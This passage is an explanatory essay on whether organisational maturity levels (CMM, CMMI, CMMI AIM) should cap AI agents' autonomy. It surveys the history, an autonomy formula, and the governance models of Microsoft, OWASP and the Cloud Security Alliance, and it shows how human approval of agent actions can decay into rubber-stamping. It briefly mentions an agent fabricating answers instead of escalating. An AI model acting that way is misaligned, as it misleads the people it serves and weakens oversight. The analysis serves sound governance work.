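# Organisational maturity levels as a test for widening AI agents' autonomy

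## Maturity levels, AI agents and the rule that joins them

A maturity level is a grade, usually from 1 to 5, for how well an organisation defines, follows, measures and improves its working practices. Software engineers have used such grades since the late 1980s, first under the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) and then under its successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI). An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with tools to reach a goal. Some proposals would now let a company give its agents more freedom as its maturity grade rises. The question is whether that grade should decide what the agents may do unsupervised.

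Nobody designed the ladder for that. Its inventors wanted to judge software contractors, and that purpose shaped what a level measures.

### A ladder for judging contractors

The US Department of Defense was the first customer for maturity levels. *Characterizing the Software Process* (Humphrey, 1987) reports that by the mid-1980s software costs were growing by about 12% a year and software problems were disrupting the schedules of many weapons programmes. Carnegie Mellon University had opened the Software Engineering Institute in December 1984 with the department's funding to work on the problem. Watts Humphrey joined the institute from IBM in 1986, and the US Air Force asked the institute for a standard way to tell which contractors could write software competently.

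Humphrey built on a grid from the quality consultant Philip Crosby's 1979 book *Quality Is Free*, which set out five stages in how a company handles quality, from "uncertainty" to "certainty". Ron Radice and others, working under Humphrey at IBM, adapted the grid to software, and Humphrey then added the idea of maturity levels. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) gives this history and traces it back to the statistical quality control that Walter Shewhart developed in the 1930s. The idea is that a process people repeat in roughly the same way gives roughly the same result, and that only then can anyone tell whether a change has improved it. Paulk and his colleagues concede that the fit with software is loose, since a software team mostly designs things rather than replicating them as a factory does.

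Humphrey published the five levels in June 1987, after trials with about 35 projects in ten organisations. *A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors* (Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues, 1987) followed in September with a questionnaire for assessors. Its first premise, which the later models keep, was that the quality of a software product comes largely from the quality of the process behind it. The institute released the full CMM in 1991 and revised it in 1993.

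Other engineering disciplines then wrote maturity models, and companies ended up using several at once. CMMI, released in 2000, merged the models for software, systems engineering and integrated product development. Carnegie Mellon later moved it into a separate CMMI Institute. ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and governance, acquired the institute in 2016. ISACA's *CMMI Updates Take Performance Improvements to the Next Level* describes the 2018 version as a shift from compliance with processes to measured business outcomes, though ISACA is describing its own product. Version 3.0 came out in April 2023, and in 2026 the institute launched a maturity model for AI governance, as Salivio (2026) reported in *CMMI launches AI maturity model for governance teams*.

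### Code review at each of the five levels

In a code review, programmers read a colleague's code to find errors before the code goes into the product. Humphrey's rule of thumb was that finding and fixing an error takes one to four working hours in code review and 15 to 20 in system testing, though he admitted that there was little published data. The 1987 questionnaire assigns each of its yes-or-no questions to a maturity level, so its questions about code show fairly exactly what changes from one level to the next.

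At level 1, Initial, reviews happen when a good team or a stubborn manager insists on them. Reviews do not obviously help to ship the product, so under a deadline "they seem expendable", in Humphrey's words. His test was to watch an organisation in a crisis. If it abandons its procedures and falls back on coding and testing, it is probably at level 1, whatever its manuals contain.

Level 2, Repeatable, is about project management. Its questions on code are more about controlling it than reading it. They cover who may change the code and under what circumstances, and whether the project keeps statistics on the errors it finds. Whether code is reviewed may vary by project. At level 3, Defined, the organisation has a standard process that includes review. Humphrey and colleagues had assessors check that reviews take place, that review leaders are formally trained, and that somebody tracks each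 action item from a review until it is closed.

At level 4, Managed, the organisation puts numbers on its reviews. One is coverage, the percentage of the code that reviewers have read. Another is review efficiency:

review efficiency = errors found in review ÷ (errors found in review + errors found in later testing)

If reviewers catch 60 errors and the tests before delivery catch another 40, efficiency is 60%. The organisation also forecasts how many errors it will find and compares the forecast with the actual count. At level 5, Optimizing, it uses those data to prevent errors. If reviewers keep finding the same mistake in how teams handle dates, for example, the organisation looks for the cause and changes its process, perhaps by giving every team one tested routine for dates.

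CMMI kept the five levels but renamed level 2 Managed and level 4 Quantitatively Managed, so "managed" means level 4 in the older documents and level 2 in the newer ones.

Deciding which level a practice belongs to is partly a matter of judgement. The 1987 questionnaire put standards for code review at level 4, and the CMM moved them down to level 3 (Paulk and Garcia, 1994, *The Impact of Evolving the Capability Maturity Model to Version 1.1*). Paulk and colleagues accept that even a level 1 or level 2 organisation may hold useful peer reviews, but they argue that reviews cannot be fully effective unless people keep holding them "even when fires threaten the project". A level therefore indicates how consistent an organisation is across projects and under pressure, and is much weaker evidence of how good any one review is.

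Levels 4 and 5 also began as something close to conjecture. In 1993 so few organisations had reached them that they were defined by analogy with other industries. Moving from level 1 to level 2 was expected to take several years, and each later step about two years.

### What an appraisal examines

An appraisal is a formal assessment in which a trained team examines documents and interviews staff to assign a maturity level. In the 1993 version, people at the site first fill in a questionnaire. The team tallies the answers, decides what to investigate further, and then visits to interview staff and read documents. It writes up strengths and weaknesses, then produces a profile of the process areas the organisation has and has not satisfied. A process area is a group of related practices, such as managing requirements, that an assessor rates together. Detailed rules determine how these ratings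 combine into a single level.

The evidence mostly shows activity. If a contractor claimed to have a certain group, Humphrey and colleagues told assessors to request its members' names and recent minutes. For a claimed procedure, assessors were to request the controlling document and its revision history; for a measurement, the three latest reports; and for a tool, a demonstration. These requests help distinguish practices in use from those that exist only on paper, but they do not involve testing the software.

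The institute ran two kinds of appraisal from the start. In a process assessment, an organisation worked collaboratively to find its own weaknesses. In a capability evaluation, a buyer's team acted more like auditors, because its findings would help to choose a contractor or set an award fee. A rule that ties AI permissions to a maturity level makes every appraisal more like a capability evaluation, because the organisation stands to gain from the result.

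Today's formal version is the benchmark appraisal. According to the blog Ask the CMMI Appraiser (2025), a team of at least four carries it out under a certified lead appraiser, and the rating lasts three years. A lighter appraisal by a team of two can extend the rating by up to two years if little in the organisation has changed.

### Staged and continuous models

Under a staged model, an organisation reaches a level only when it has every practice required at that level and below in place. A continuous model grades each process separately and does not have to give the organisation one overall level.

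The difference matters most for organisations that are strong in some areas and weak in others. CMMI version 1.3, published in 2010, had 22 process areas, seven of them at level 2. A company with excellent code review and control over changes to its code, but poor project planning, would get a staged grade of level 1 because planning is one of the seven. Its continuous grade would be a profile with a capability level from 0 to 3 for each area, showing both the strength and the gap. Version 1.3 also had rules for converting a profile into an overall level. For instance, an organisation counted as level 3 when every area assigned to levels 2 and 3 had reached capability level 3.

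Later versions combined the two forms into one model and kept both kinds of grade. CMMI Institute's 2024 leaflet *CMMI Appraisals* lists maturity levels 1 to 5 for predefined sets of areas and capability levels for single areas.

Paulk and colleagues defended the staged form by arguing that skipping levels is counterproductive because each level is the foundation for the next. They added that a process without its foundation fails under stress, when people need it most. If they are right, poor planning matters even when the decision is about code review, but anyone who doubts the argument will want to see the profile.

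### Maturity, capability and permission

An agent's permission has two parts. Its scope is the set of tasks it may do and the data, tools and money it may use. Its autonomy level is a grade for how far it may act without a person approving or watching each step. The two can vary independently. An agent that reads a company's entire codebase but only suggests changes has wide scope and little autonomy, while an agent that may restart one server at any hour without asking has narrow scope and a lot of autonomy.

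An autonomy scale might have four grades. At grade 1, the agent suggests and a person acts. At grade 2, the agent takes each step only after a person approves it. At grade 3, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. At grade 4, it acts by itself and people check a sample of its work afterwards.

A firm's maturity, an agent's capability and an agent's permission are different things. Maturity describes the organisation. Capability is what the agent can do on a given kind of task, and how dependably. Permission is someone's decision, good or bad, about what the agent may do. CMMI's term "capability level" can cause confusion here, because it means a grade for one process area in an organisation, not the ability of an AI system.

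A firm's maturity, its agent's capability and the autonomy it gives the agent can vary independently. A firm at any level from 1 to 5 can install a poor agent or a very good one, and can allow it far more or far less autonomy than its capability warrants. An agent's capability can also change overnight when its developer releases a new model, whereas a firm's benchmark rating may stand for three years.

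### The gate as a formula

An organisational gate is a rule that forbids an agent more scope or autonomy until the organisation running it reaches a set maturity level. A sensible version would not let the level decide everything, because even the best-run company should not turn a bad agent loose. It would add the level to two limits that most people would accept anyway:

permitted autonomy = min(C, R, G)

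Here C is the highest autonomy level that the agent's tested capability on the task supports. R is the highest that the task's risk allows, given how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone could undo it. G is the highest that the gate allows at the organisation's present maturity level. The lowest of the three caps applies, so a high cap cannot make up for a low one. Scope follows the same rule, so an agent may touch only what all three limits include.

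Suppose an insurer wants an agent to repair faults in its claims software. The agent has tested well enough for grade 4. A bad repair could delay payments, but staff can reverse it within minutes, so the risk cap is 3. The insurer is at maturity level 2, and the gate limits level 2 organisations to grade 2. The agent's grade is therefore min(4, 3, 2) = 2, and a person approves every repair. If the insurer reaches maturity level 3 and the gate then allows grade 3, the agent may work under observation. Reaching level 5 would not raise the grade for this task further, because the risk cap stays at 3.

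The third cap makes a difference only when it is lower than the other two. In those cases the agent is good enough and the task is safe enough for more autonomy, and only the organisation's grade limits the agent. The dispute is about whether the grade is informative enough to justify that limit.

G also needs a table that converts maturity levels to autonomy levels, and CMMI does not contain one. Both scales are ordinal, which means they rank things without fixing the distance between them, so arithmetic cannot show that maturity level 3 "equals" autonomy level 3. Whoever writes the table has to defend each row with evidence.

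### Four claims behind the third cap

Such a defence needs four claims, and the people who built the CMM had already expressed doubts that bear on each.

Assessors must agree on the level. If one competent team could rate an insurer at level 2 and another could rate it at level 3, the agent's autonomy would depend on which team did the assessment. Paulk and colleagues warned that results may differ "even on successive applications of the same method". One reason they gave is that "organisation" can mean a site, a division or a profit centre, and another is that teams may look at different samples of projects. Both would matter for a gate. For example, the unit that holds the rating may not be the unit that runs the agent.

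The level must also predict results. According to the 1993 report, maturity "helps to predict" whether a project will meet its goals, and as an organisation moves up the levels, its projects should land closer to their targets on average, the spread around the targets should narrow, and the targets themselves should improve. These claims concern cost, schedule, functionality and quality. To serve as a gate for agents' autonomy, the level must predict how often unsupervised agents cause harm and how quickly the organisation notices. Separate evidence is needed to show that organisations that manage software well also supervise agents well, though this may well be true.

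The grade must also still predict results once something depends on it. Humphrey wrote in 1987 that process data become less reliable when managers use them to evaluate individuals or teams, since few people can be counted on to report accurately on their own performance. Paulk and Garcia worried about organisations that "emphasize getting a good score", and about improvement programmes that consisted of turning "No" answers into "Yes" answers on the old questionnaire. Their 1993 revision dropped subjective words such as "effective" from the goals and described the state of the process instead of its results, to make ratings easier to decide. That probably helps assessors to agree, but it also moves the grade a little further from the results it is supposed to predict.

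Last, the prediction must hold for agents. The early documents give reasons to think it does and reasons to doubt it. One premise of the 1987 assessment method was that an organisation's level of technology should suit the maturity of its process, and Humphrey thought advanced technology could probably be useful at level 3. He argued that an organisation at level 2 relies on its experience of similar work, and that a new tool can make that experience irrelevant and do more harm than good. This argument is recognisably an early form of the organisational gate. But Paulk and colleagues noted that new technologies and applications make results more variable and so lower an organisation's process capability, although they expected mature organisations to catch the problems sooner. The technology on the 1987 questionnaire consisted of tools such as interactive debuggers and automated test generators,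 which did nothing until a programmer used them.

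## The case for letting an organisation's level set its agents' scope

An AI agent can change code, move money or answer a customer without a person approving each step. When it does, the damage from a mistake depends on who owns the agent, which systems it can reach, whether anyone reads its logs, how fast staff can undo its work and whom they call when they cannot. Supporters of tying an agent's scope to its organisation's level argue that the organisation has to supply these controls, that building them takes a long time, and that an assessor can check them before the agent has done any work. A common scale would also let boards, customers and regulators compare organisations.

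### Why the organisation matters more as approval falls away

Take again the insurer's agent that repairs claims software. The expected harm from each repair is roughly

expected delayed payments = p × (1 − c) × d × T

Here p is the chance that a repair is bad, c is the share of bad repairs that a person catches before they take effect, d is the number of payments a bad repair delays per hour, and T is the number of hours until staff notice and reverse it. The agent's capability largely determines p. Its autonomy determines c, which falls to zero when nobody reviews repairs in advance. T depends on the insurer's alerts, its logs and its ability to restore the old version.

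Suppose p is 1 in 1,000, d is 40, and reviewers catch 90% of bad repairs. A well-run insurer reverses a bad repair in half an hour, while a badly run one hears about it from customers two days later. With reviewers, the well-run insurer expects 0.002 delayed payments per repair and the badly run one 0.192. Without reviewers, the figures rise to 0.02 and 1.92. Dropping the review adds few delayed payments at the well-run insurer, where the unsupervised agent still causes only about a tenth as many as the same agent does under supervision at the badly run insurer.

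The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what the gate would add to the other two caps on autonomy. The risk cap already allows for how easily someone could undo a mistake, but it takes little account of whether anyone at this particular company would notice the mistake and know what to do. A maturity level is supposed to fill that gap.

Microsoft's *Pillar 3*, the governance and security part of its guidance on adopting agents, gives a supporting example of an agent that handles complaints by email, chat and voice, and can read customers' history and transactions. Microsoft rates an attempt by the agent to reach data outside its scope as likely but low in impact, since access controls block the request. It rates the agent making up answers when unsure, instead of passing the case to a person, as likely and high in impact. Preventing this takes an escalation protocol with clear thresholds,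 which staff at the company using the agent have to write. The ratings come from a teaching exercise and were not measured, but the logic is sound, because the same misbehaviour can be trivial or serious depending on the controls and procedures around the agent.

The speed of agents strengthens the argument. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, co-led a 2026 report on agents for the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes security guidance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), Fogel argued that agents work at machine speed and so need equally fast monitoring. That means live baselines of normal behaviour, ways to contain or stop an agent in real time, and short-lived credentials that let staff trace and limit each action. A weekly look at the logs may be enough for an assistant that drafts text, but not for an agent that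 can make a thousand changes in a morning.

### What only the organisation can supply

Many of the failures that Microsoft warns about come from how organisations manage their agents, and a better AI model would not fix them. Teams create agents without a reliable registry or an accountable owner, so audits and incident response are slow. Nobody knows who must approve a change or who can halt a deployment. After an incident, staff switch the agents off altogether and go back to manual work.

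Some of the other controls are less clearly organisation-wide. A team can give one agent a read-only account, or keep a tested backup of one system, even if the rest of the company is poorly run. The argument is strongest for things that departments share, such as the identity system, the incident team and the authority to shut an agent down when a manager wants to keep it running.

These shared controls also take time, because each depends on earlier ones. For example, a company cannot sensibly escalate incidents by type of agent before it knows which agents it has. Microsoft advises a company at the lowest level to name an owner for each agent, start basic logging and write incident procedures. At the next level, the company sorts its agents by how much damage they could do and sets up basic escalation paths. A central registry and formal oversight of riskier uses come at the level after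 that.

Fogel judged that most organisations deploy agents faster than they can govern them, and that their governance still suits "copilots", assistants that mostly make suggestions to a person. If that is right, advice alone may be too weak, because the team that wants an agent gains from it immediately, while the controls come later or never. A gate would require the controls to come first. Fogel's remark is an expert's impression, though, and a vendor of AI security has some interest in the conclusion.

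### Before the agent has a record

The best argument for a gate is that an organisation's controls can be inspected before an agent has built up a deployment record. That record consists of the measured results of one agent version doing one kind of task in one setting, so it is empty on the first day and may be nearly empty again after each new model release. Somebody still has to decide how much the agent may do in those first weeks. To inform that decision, an assessor can ask to see the registry, pick an agent at random and check whether its named owner still works there. Better still, the assessor can raise a false alarm on a Sunday and time how long it takes someone to stop the agent.

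Laboratory tests of the agent also help, but they cannot show how this company's staff will react or reveal every problem with the agent itself. Microsoft notes that bias and misuse typically appear after an agent goes live, as prompts, data and patterns of use change. A company that deploys an agent therefore relies partly on its own ability to catch what the tests missed.

This supports a maturity requirement at the start more than a permanent one. After 50,000 repairs with good records of every failure, the insurer knows a lot about how its agent and staff behave together, and a general grade adds much less. Supporters of a permanent requirement could reply that the record covers only ordinary weeks, while the grade is meant to indicate how the organisation would handle a bad one. Humphrey's test, which was to watch an organisation in a crisis, had the same purpose.

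### A common scale for outsiders

A regulator cannot study every agent in every company, and a customer usually has no access to a supplier's logs, so a grade gives both something to compare. CMMI Institute makes this case most directly for its new model, CMMI Artificial Intelligence Maturity (AIM). *CMMI AIM* (2026) offers boards a single model in place of fragmented practices, and a way to benchmark their organisation. It also maps the model's practices to several international standards on AI and risk, so a company can prepare for more than one kind of audit at once. In its launch announcement, ISACA names regulatory agencies among the intended beneficiaries and compliance checking among the uses.

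Safety rules in transport offer a precedent. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, compares agents with self-driving vehicles and drones. Drone rules set stricter requirements for certification, operator training and operational controls when a drone has more autonomy in a crowded or complicated place. Permission to fly depends partly on who operates the drone, and supporters of a maturity gate want the same for agents. But the requirements depend on the flight, so the comparison supports a list of specific conditions better than it supports one grade for everything the operator does.

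Supporters can also cite Google Cloud's survey report *The State of AI Security & Governance* (2025), which found that organisations with formal governance were twice as likely to adopt agentic AI. Governance may make companies confident enough to use agents, or companies keen on agents may set up governance because they need it. Either way, the finding does not show that agents cause less harm at companies with formal governance.

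### Describing, advising and forbidding

Maturity models can affect an agent's permissions in different ways. A descriptive model only grades the organisation, and others decide what follows from the grade. An advisory model contains advice on what the organisation should do when its controls are too weak for its agents. A prohibitive model contains a rule that the agent may not act until some condition is met. Only a prohibitive model could supply the third cap in the formula, and only if the condition is the organisation's grade.

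None of the models discussed here contains such a gate. OWASP's comes closest.

CMMI AIM adds AI-related content to all 31 practice areas in CMMI and groups them into eight domains: data, development, people, safety, security, services, suppliers and "virtual", which covers remote collaboration. Nearly half of the practices have additions specific to AI, and the rest are the same practices that CMMI applies to any organisation. CMMI Institute, which set the launch for July 2026, promises independent appraisal and progressive maturity levels. Lead appraisers take an extra course on AI to conduct these appraisals.

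The model also distinguishes AI that assists people with decisions, AI that performs activities under human oversight, and AI that performs them independently. These scenarios are meant to help an organisation work out which guidance applies to it, rather than to set permissions. CMMI Institute does not say that a company must reach a given level before it runs fully autonomous AI.

Anyone using an AIM rating as a gate would need to check which domains the appraisal covered. According to ISACA, the required domains are data, security, and either development or services or both. The others are optional, including safety, which deals with the severity and likelihood of harm from AI. A company could apparently earn a rating without having that domain appraised. The model's pilot appraisals covered Infosys, Government Technical Services Corporation and IBM Consulting, and IBM Consulting had also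 sponsored the working group that wrote the AI content.

Microsoft's *Agentic AI adoption maturity model* is advisory and based on the CMM. It keeps the names of the CMM's first three levels but numbers the levels from 100 to 500. A company grades itself, without an outside appraiser, on five "pillars": AI strategy and experience, business strategy, governance and security, technology and data, and organisation and culture. Microsoft's *How to use the agentic AI adoption maturity model* tells companies to rely on evidence instead of aspiration, and to record what is consistently true instead of isolated successes.

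The governance and security pillar bears most directly on what agents may do. In outline, it looks like this:

| Level | Ownership and approval | Monitoring | When something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Initial | No standards for agents and no clear owners | None dedicated to agents | Users discover problems by chance |
| 200 Repeatable | Some approval steps, applied unevenly | Basic, often from the platform's standard reports | A few knowledgeable people react |
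| 300 Defined | Standard approvals for each class of agent, and a central registry | Audit logs and set measures such as error rates | Staff follow a documented escalation process |
| 400 Capable | Teams approve low-risk agents themselves, within central standards | Continuous, with alerts for anomalies | Response plans cover risks specific to AI |
| 500 Efficient | Controls and autonomy differ by tier of agent | Predictive | Systems detect and fix many problems automatically |

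At Level 300 a company classifies each agent by purpose, criticality and autonomy, and requires an impact assessment for high-risk agents. This links the company's level to agents' permissions, but through the class of agent. Microsoft recommends baseline standards before widespread adoption, but does not tell a company at Level 200 to keep its most critical agents switched off. Microsoft's *Agentic Transformation Patterns* warns that starting with the wrong kind of agent project for one's maturity level is a main reason that agents "stall". A stalled project is a commercial problem, so the advice would need a different justification, and probably different thresholds, if the aim were to prevent harm.

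OWASP's model also advises, but in the language of prohibition. Fogel presented it in June 2026, the day after OWASP published the report that contains it, OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. The model is a grid. One side sorts AI systems into six types:

- AT0, tools that staff use without the organisation's knowledge or approval
- AT1, assistants that a vendor fully controls
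- AT2, AI platforms that hold the organisation's data but cannot run arbitrary code
- AT3, agents that staff configure without writing code, and that act on real data
- AT4, agents that write and run code
- AT5, agents that the organisation builds itself

The other side grades governance from 0 to 3. At level 0, nobody has recognised that agents bring risks of their own. Level 1 covers pilot projects without defined limits on autonomy. At level 2, the organisation has formal policies and a named owner, and a person must take part in high-impact decisions. Monitoring is still only periodic. Level 3 adds continuous monitoring, "kill switches" that pause an agent's autonomy, and policies that software can enforce.

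The organisation finds the grid cell that corresponds to its agent and its governance. A green cell means that the two match, a yellow cell means that the security team may not see everything, and a red cell means that the governance is too weak. "Don't operate in the red cells," Fogel told the audience. An organisation in a red cell can either build controls made for agents or cut the agent's permissions and autonomy until the existing controls are enough. A gate would require those cuts. However, OWASP has no power over the companies that read its reports, and the organisation grades itself. For the grid to become a binding gate, a board, a customer or a regulator would have to adopt it and check the result.

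The grid's agent types and governance levels both complicate its use as a gate. The six types mostly reflect who built the system and what it can execute, so a higher number does not always mean more autonomy. An in-house agent that only suggests refunds is AT5, while an AT4 agent may rewrite code overnight. The governance levels already include some rules about what agents may do. For example, an organisation reaches level 2 partly by requiring human approval for high-impact decisions. A rule that level 2 organisations must keep that approval would be partly circular, and evidence that they have fewer incidents might only show that human approval works.

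The Cloud Security Alliance grades individual agents. It holds that controls, oversight and accountability should increase with a system's autonomy. *The Agentic Trust Framework*, also from the Alliance, describes how an organisation moves each agent from initial deployment to greater autonomy, with criteria and controls at every stage. An organisation can adopt the framework with its existing security tools. An agent that fails the criteria should stay at its current stage, so the framework does restrict autonomy, but based on the agent's results rather than the company's overall level.

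### A strict condition without a grade

An organisation can forbid agents from taking certain actions without using a maturity ladder. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), Laurent Goujon, chief technology officer of IBM Consulting France, sets out a design for large companies called the AAM/5C model. His central rule is that an agent may propose anything but may act only with explicit authorisation, under continuous audit, and in a way that someone can reverse.

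In a price change, for which Goujon gives a sample policy, the part of the system that runs the agent's work proposes the new price. A separate governance layer decides whether company policy allows it, and a security layer then issues the authorisation. An enforcement point checks that authorisation before the pricing system makes the change. This separation prevents an agent that proposes a foolish price from approving it. Read strictly, the requirement that acts be reversible would also bar an agent from sending a payment that nobody can recall.

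Goujon's rule is stricter than anything in the maturity models, and it does not depend on the organisation's overall maturity level. A company with very poor project planning could run an agent under the rule if its authorisation path worked, but a CMMI level 5 company without that path could not.

Goujon's design guarantees that every act that passes the enforcement point carries a verified authorisation, provided that such a point stands on every path to action, the cryptographic keys are intact, and the system carries out the same act that it checked. It does not guarantee that the policy is wise. The book reports no measurements. Its figures, such as fixing faults in under a minute, are targets, and Goujon recommends pilots before any wider use. He also leaves adoption by heavily regulated companies, such as large banks, to later work. AAM/5C therefore shows that someone can write a strict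 precondition without a maturity level, but not yet how well one works in practice.

It also raises a difficulty for the case for a gate. If the worry is that a company lacks logs or a way to undo mistakes, a rule can require them directly, so supporters of a general maturity level have to explain what the level adds. The most likely answer is that controls decay unless someone keeps the policies up to date, reviews the audit trail and resists pressure to approve everything, and a mature organisation is supposed to be better at that.

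### One grade for many departments

A single company-wide level hides differences between departments. The insurer's claims team might have live monitoring and a practised incident routine while its marketing department runs agents that nobody has registered. One level for both would either restrict the claims team because of marketing's faults or give marketing freedom it has not earned.

Microsoft tells companies not to combine the pillars into a single score, because that can hide critical gaps, and to plot them on a radar chart instead, where dents show where trouble is likely. It also says a company may be mature in one business domain and immature in others. Microsoft's *Pillar 5* says that adoption at Level 200 depends on motivated individuals or teams, so practice will vary from one team to the next.

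Microsoft has not been entirely consistent, because its separate readiness assessment does produce an overall score. It set the score's weights using correlations and regressions from its survey of 500 people who make or influence decisions about agents. A weighted average may be fine for planning investment, but it would be a bad test for widening agents' autonomy. With five equally weighted pillars, a company that scores 5 on four of them and 1 on governance and security averages 4.2, so its agents would get more autonomy even though the company hardly governs them.

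OWASP's answer is to apply the grid to each agentic workflow, so the claims agent and the marketing agent can fall in cells of different colours. This handles differences between agents well, but it handles differences between departments only if the organisation also grades governance in the department where the agent works, instead of using a single grade from head office.

A related drawback is that a gate would mainly restrict harmless uses, such as an agent that sorts meeting notes, because it matters only where the other two caps are higher. Microsoft warns that strict uniform controls on such agents drive staff to tools the company doesn't know about. A gate that created more hidden agents would defeat its own purpose. It could also lead staff to hold back from AI altogether. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on generative AI, called this "a vulnerability" at the June launch,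 Infosecurity Magazine reported. A sensible gate would therefore exempt low-risk tasks.

The most defensible gate would then have separate grades for the controls that the whole company shares and the controls of the unit that runs the agent, and the lower grade would set the cap. Suppose the insurer's incident team and identity system merit autonomy grade 3, the claims team merits 4 and marketing merits 1. Claims agents could then go up to 3, and marketing agents would stay at 1. Marketing's grade would no longer limit claims agents, though the grade of the company's incident team rightly still would.

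This repair makes the gate less appealing to outsiders. A regulator can compare two companies by one number each, but if each company had twelve departments, there would be 24 departmental grades and two shared ones to compare. Somebody would have to appraise them all and repeat the work whenever a team changed. The grades would also come closer to describing the conditions of a single deployment, where the insurer might soon learn more from the agent's own results.

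## The case that maturity levels mostly produce paperwork

Any gate, whether for a whole company or one department, assumes that an outside assessor can tell how people there work. Critics doubted this by 1991, a few years after evaluators began applying the levels to defence contractors. They argued that nobody had justified the order of the levels, that assessors examine documents because skill is harder to see, that the model gives too little weight to capable people, and that preparing for an appraisal takes time from better work. These claims are independent of one another, and the replies to some are much better than the replies to others.

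### Why these practices, in this order?

James Bach was a process specialist at Borland, which sold packaged software to the public. In *The Immaturity of CMM* (1994), he found no theory behind the levels, only the experience of "very knowledgeable people". By that standard, he argued, a rival model from other knowledgeable people would be just as good. He also questioned why practices were assigned to particular levels. The CMM places defect prevention at level 5, but Borland, which he put at level 1, already held project post-mortems to improve how it worked. He thought most and perhaps all of the practices could be useful at level 1, depending on the organisation. He complained that the CMM defines level 1 merely as not being at level 2, so a company that follows the model blindly may destroy informal habits that work.

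Terry Bollinger, another early critic, objected to the analogy with manufacturing. Kambic (1992) quotes him at length in *Re: SEI Process Maturity Model*, a post on the internet discussion system Usenet. Bollinger recalled a talk in which Humphrey explained software quality almost entirely in terms of detecting holes in copper sheets. When many bakeries make the same loaf, any departure from the recipe is a fault, but software is mostly design, as Paulk and colleagues conceded a year later. Bollinger warned that managers who apply a bakery's measures to software may watch the wrong things. Kambic replied that design also has repeated steps, and that departing from them can produce poor software. He granted that the particular maturity model was unproven but said that people had to start somewhere.

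Mohamed Fayad and Mauri Laitinen questioned the recommended sequence in a November 1997 column in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. They accepted that the individual practices were valuable, but argued that nobody had shown the whole list or its sequence to be necessary or sufficient for a marked improvement. They cited research by El Emam and Briand in which many organisations found it more effective to adopt change control and code reviews early than to follow the sequence. The column drew five pages of readers' letters (Waina, Jones and colleagues, 1998), and at least one reader agreed with its points about assessment.

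Bill Curtis, who had helped write the CMM, answered Bach point by point in *A Mature View of the CMM*. He traced the model's principles to quality specialists such as W. Edwards Deming and Joseph Juran. He compared its insistence on repeatable work to golf, in which a coach first gets a beginner to make the same swing twice, however ugly, and only then corrects it. As an example of how one level supports the next, he said that a project with an absurdly short schedule soon drops its code reviews, so a company has to learn to make and keep reasonable commitments (level 2) before it can rely on reviews (level 3). Similarly, a database of detailed measurements (level 4) means little if every team works differently.

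That is a good reason for at least two of the steps. But Curtis also said that no rule stops a company from adopting a practice early, and that most experienced consultants teach peer review as soon as they believe the company can protect it, even before level 3. A gate based on a staged model cannot follow that advice, because a company missing one level 2 practice stays at level 1 even if it already does peer review. If the worry is whether staff will keep checking an agent's work in a bad week, it is better to ask whether the company can protect that checking than what level it has reached.

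### Documents are easier to assess than skill

The institute's capability evaluations graded defence contractors. In *A critical look at software capability evaluations*, Bollinger and McGowan (1991) examined the statistical reliability of the grading and concluded that the system was so flawed that the institute should abandon it rather than modify it. In *A Critical Look at Software Capability Evaluations: An Update* (2009), they recalled that evaluators had set a company's level from 85 yes-or-no questions. They called this "an astonishingly sparse data set" for a label that could bar the company from bidding on federal contracts.

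A yes-or-no question can establish whether a procedure exists, but it is a poor way to judge the skill of the people who follow it. Humphrey and colleagues accepted in the institute's 1987 method that a full assessment should cover staff experience, but they put the suggested questions about it in an addendum. Bach expected companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Lotus to rate at level 1, however good their products, because many packaged-software firms rarely managed their requirements documents as formally as level 2 demanded. Fayad and Laitinen pointed out that a company may track its projects well and still fail the criterion because it tracks them by person or team instead of by activity.

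Humphrey and Curtis (1991), in *Comments on 'a critical look'*, replied that Bollinger and McGowan had misunderstood the evaluations, including their purpose and statistics. Most importantly, the institute told its evaluators not to base contract recommendations on maturity grades. Curtis later added that evaluators learned to compare the risks of hiring each bidder by using its profile of strengths and weaknesses. This defends the evaluations fairly well, but it weakens the case for an organisational gate, which would base a decision on the grade itself. The institute had told evaluators not to do that even when they used the levels for their intended purpose.

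Bollinger and McGowan had softened their criticism by 2009. They described CMMI as a collection of reasonable practices, and as the best current answer to what is necessary, though not sufficient, for truly important software. This partly supports using a gate, which treats the level as necessary and leaves the rest to the caps for capability and risk. But even if the practices are necessary, the grade may not be a good measure of whether a company follows them.

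### An approval policy that nobody has time to follow

Decoupling is a gap between the practices an organisation documents and the work it does. Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave the classic explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that many formal structures reflect society's rules, which they called myths, about what a rational organisation looks like. An organisation that adopts these structures gains legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not the structures help with the work. It then keeps them apart from its daily activity. Meyer and Rowan wrote that such organisations rely on "a logic of confidence and good faith" instead of inspection.

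Suppose the insurer's corporate customers start asking how it controls the agent that repairs its claims software. The insurer writes a policy requiring a named engineer to read and approve every repair before it takes effect. The board signs the policy, the engineers take a short course, and a developer adds an approval button to the software. At this point, everyone involved may well intend to follow the policy.

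Then the agent starts proposing 150 repairs a day. The engineer on duty has two hours for approvals and needs ten minutes to read a repair properly, so she has time for 12. If she held back the other 138, faults would pile up and claims would go unpaid, and her manager answers for unpaid claims. So she reads 12 and approves the rest without reading them. The policy stays because customers like it, and nobody examines the unread approvals because someone would then have to choose between dropping the policy and accepting a backlog.

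An assessor arrives and asks for the policy, its revision history and a sample of approvals. Every repair has a name and a time beside it, so the practice passes. But the harm from bad repairs depends on c, the share of them that a person catches in advance. If the engineer catches 90% of the bad repairs among those she reads, and bad repairs are no more common in that group than in the rest, then

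c = 0.9 × 12/150 ≈ 0.07

The policy implies 0.9. With the earlier figures for a well-run insurer, the expected number of delayed payments per repair is almost 0.019 instead of 0.002, close to the 0.02 expected with no review.

The engineer need not have lied to anyone, and a request for documents would not reveal the problem. The timestamps in the approval log might reveal it, since many approvals would be seconds apart. The assessor could also slip ten deliberately faulty repairs into the queue, block them from going live, and count how many the engineer rejects.

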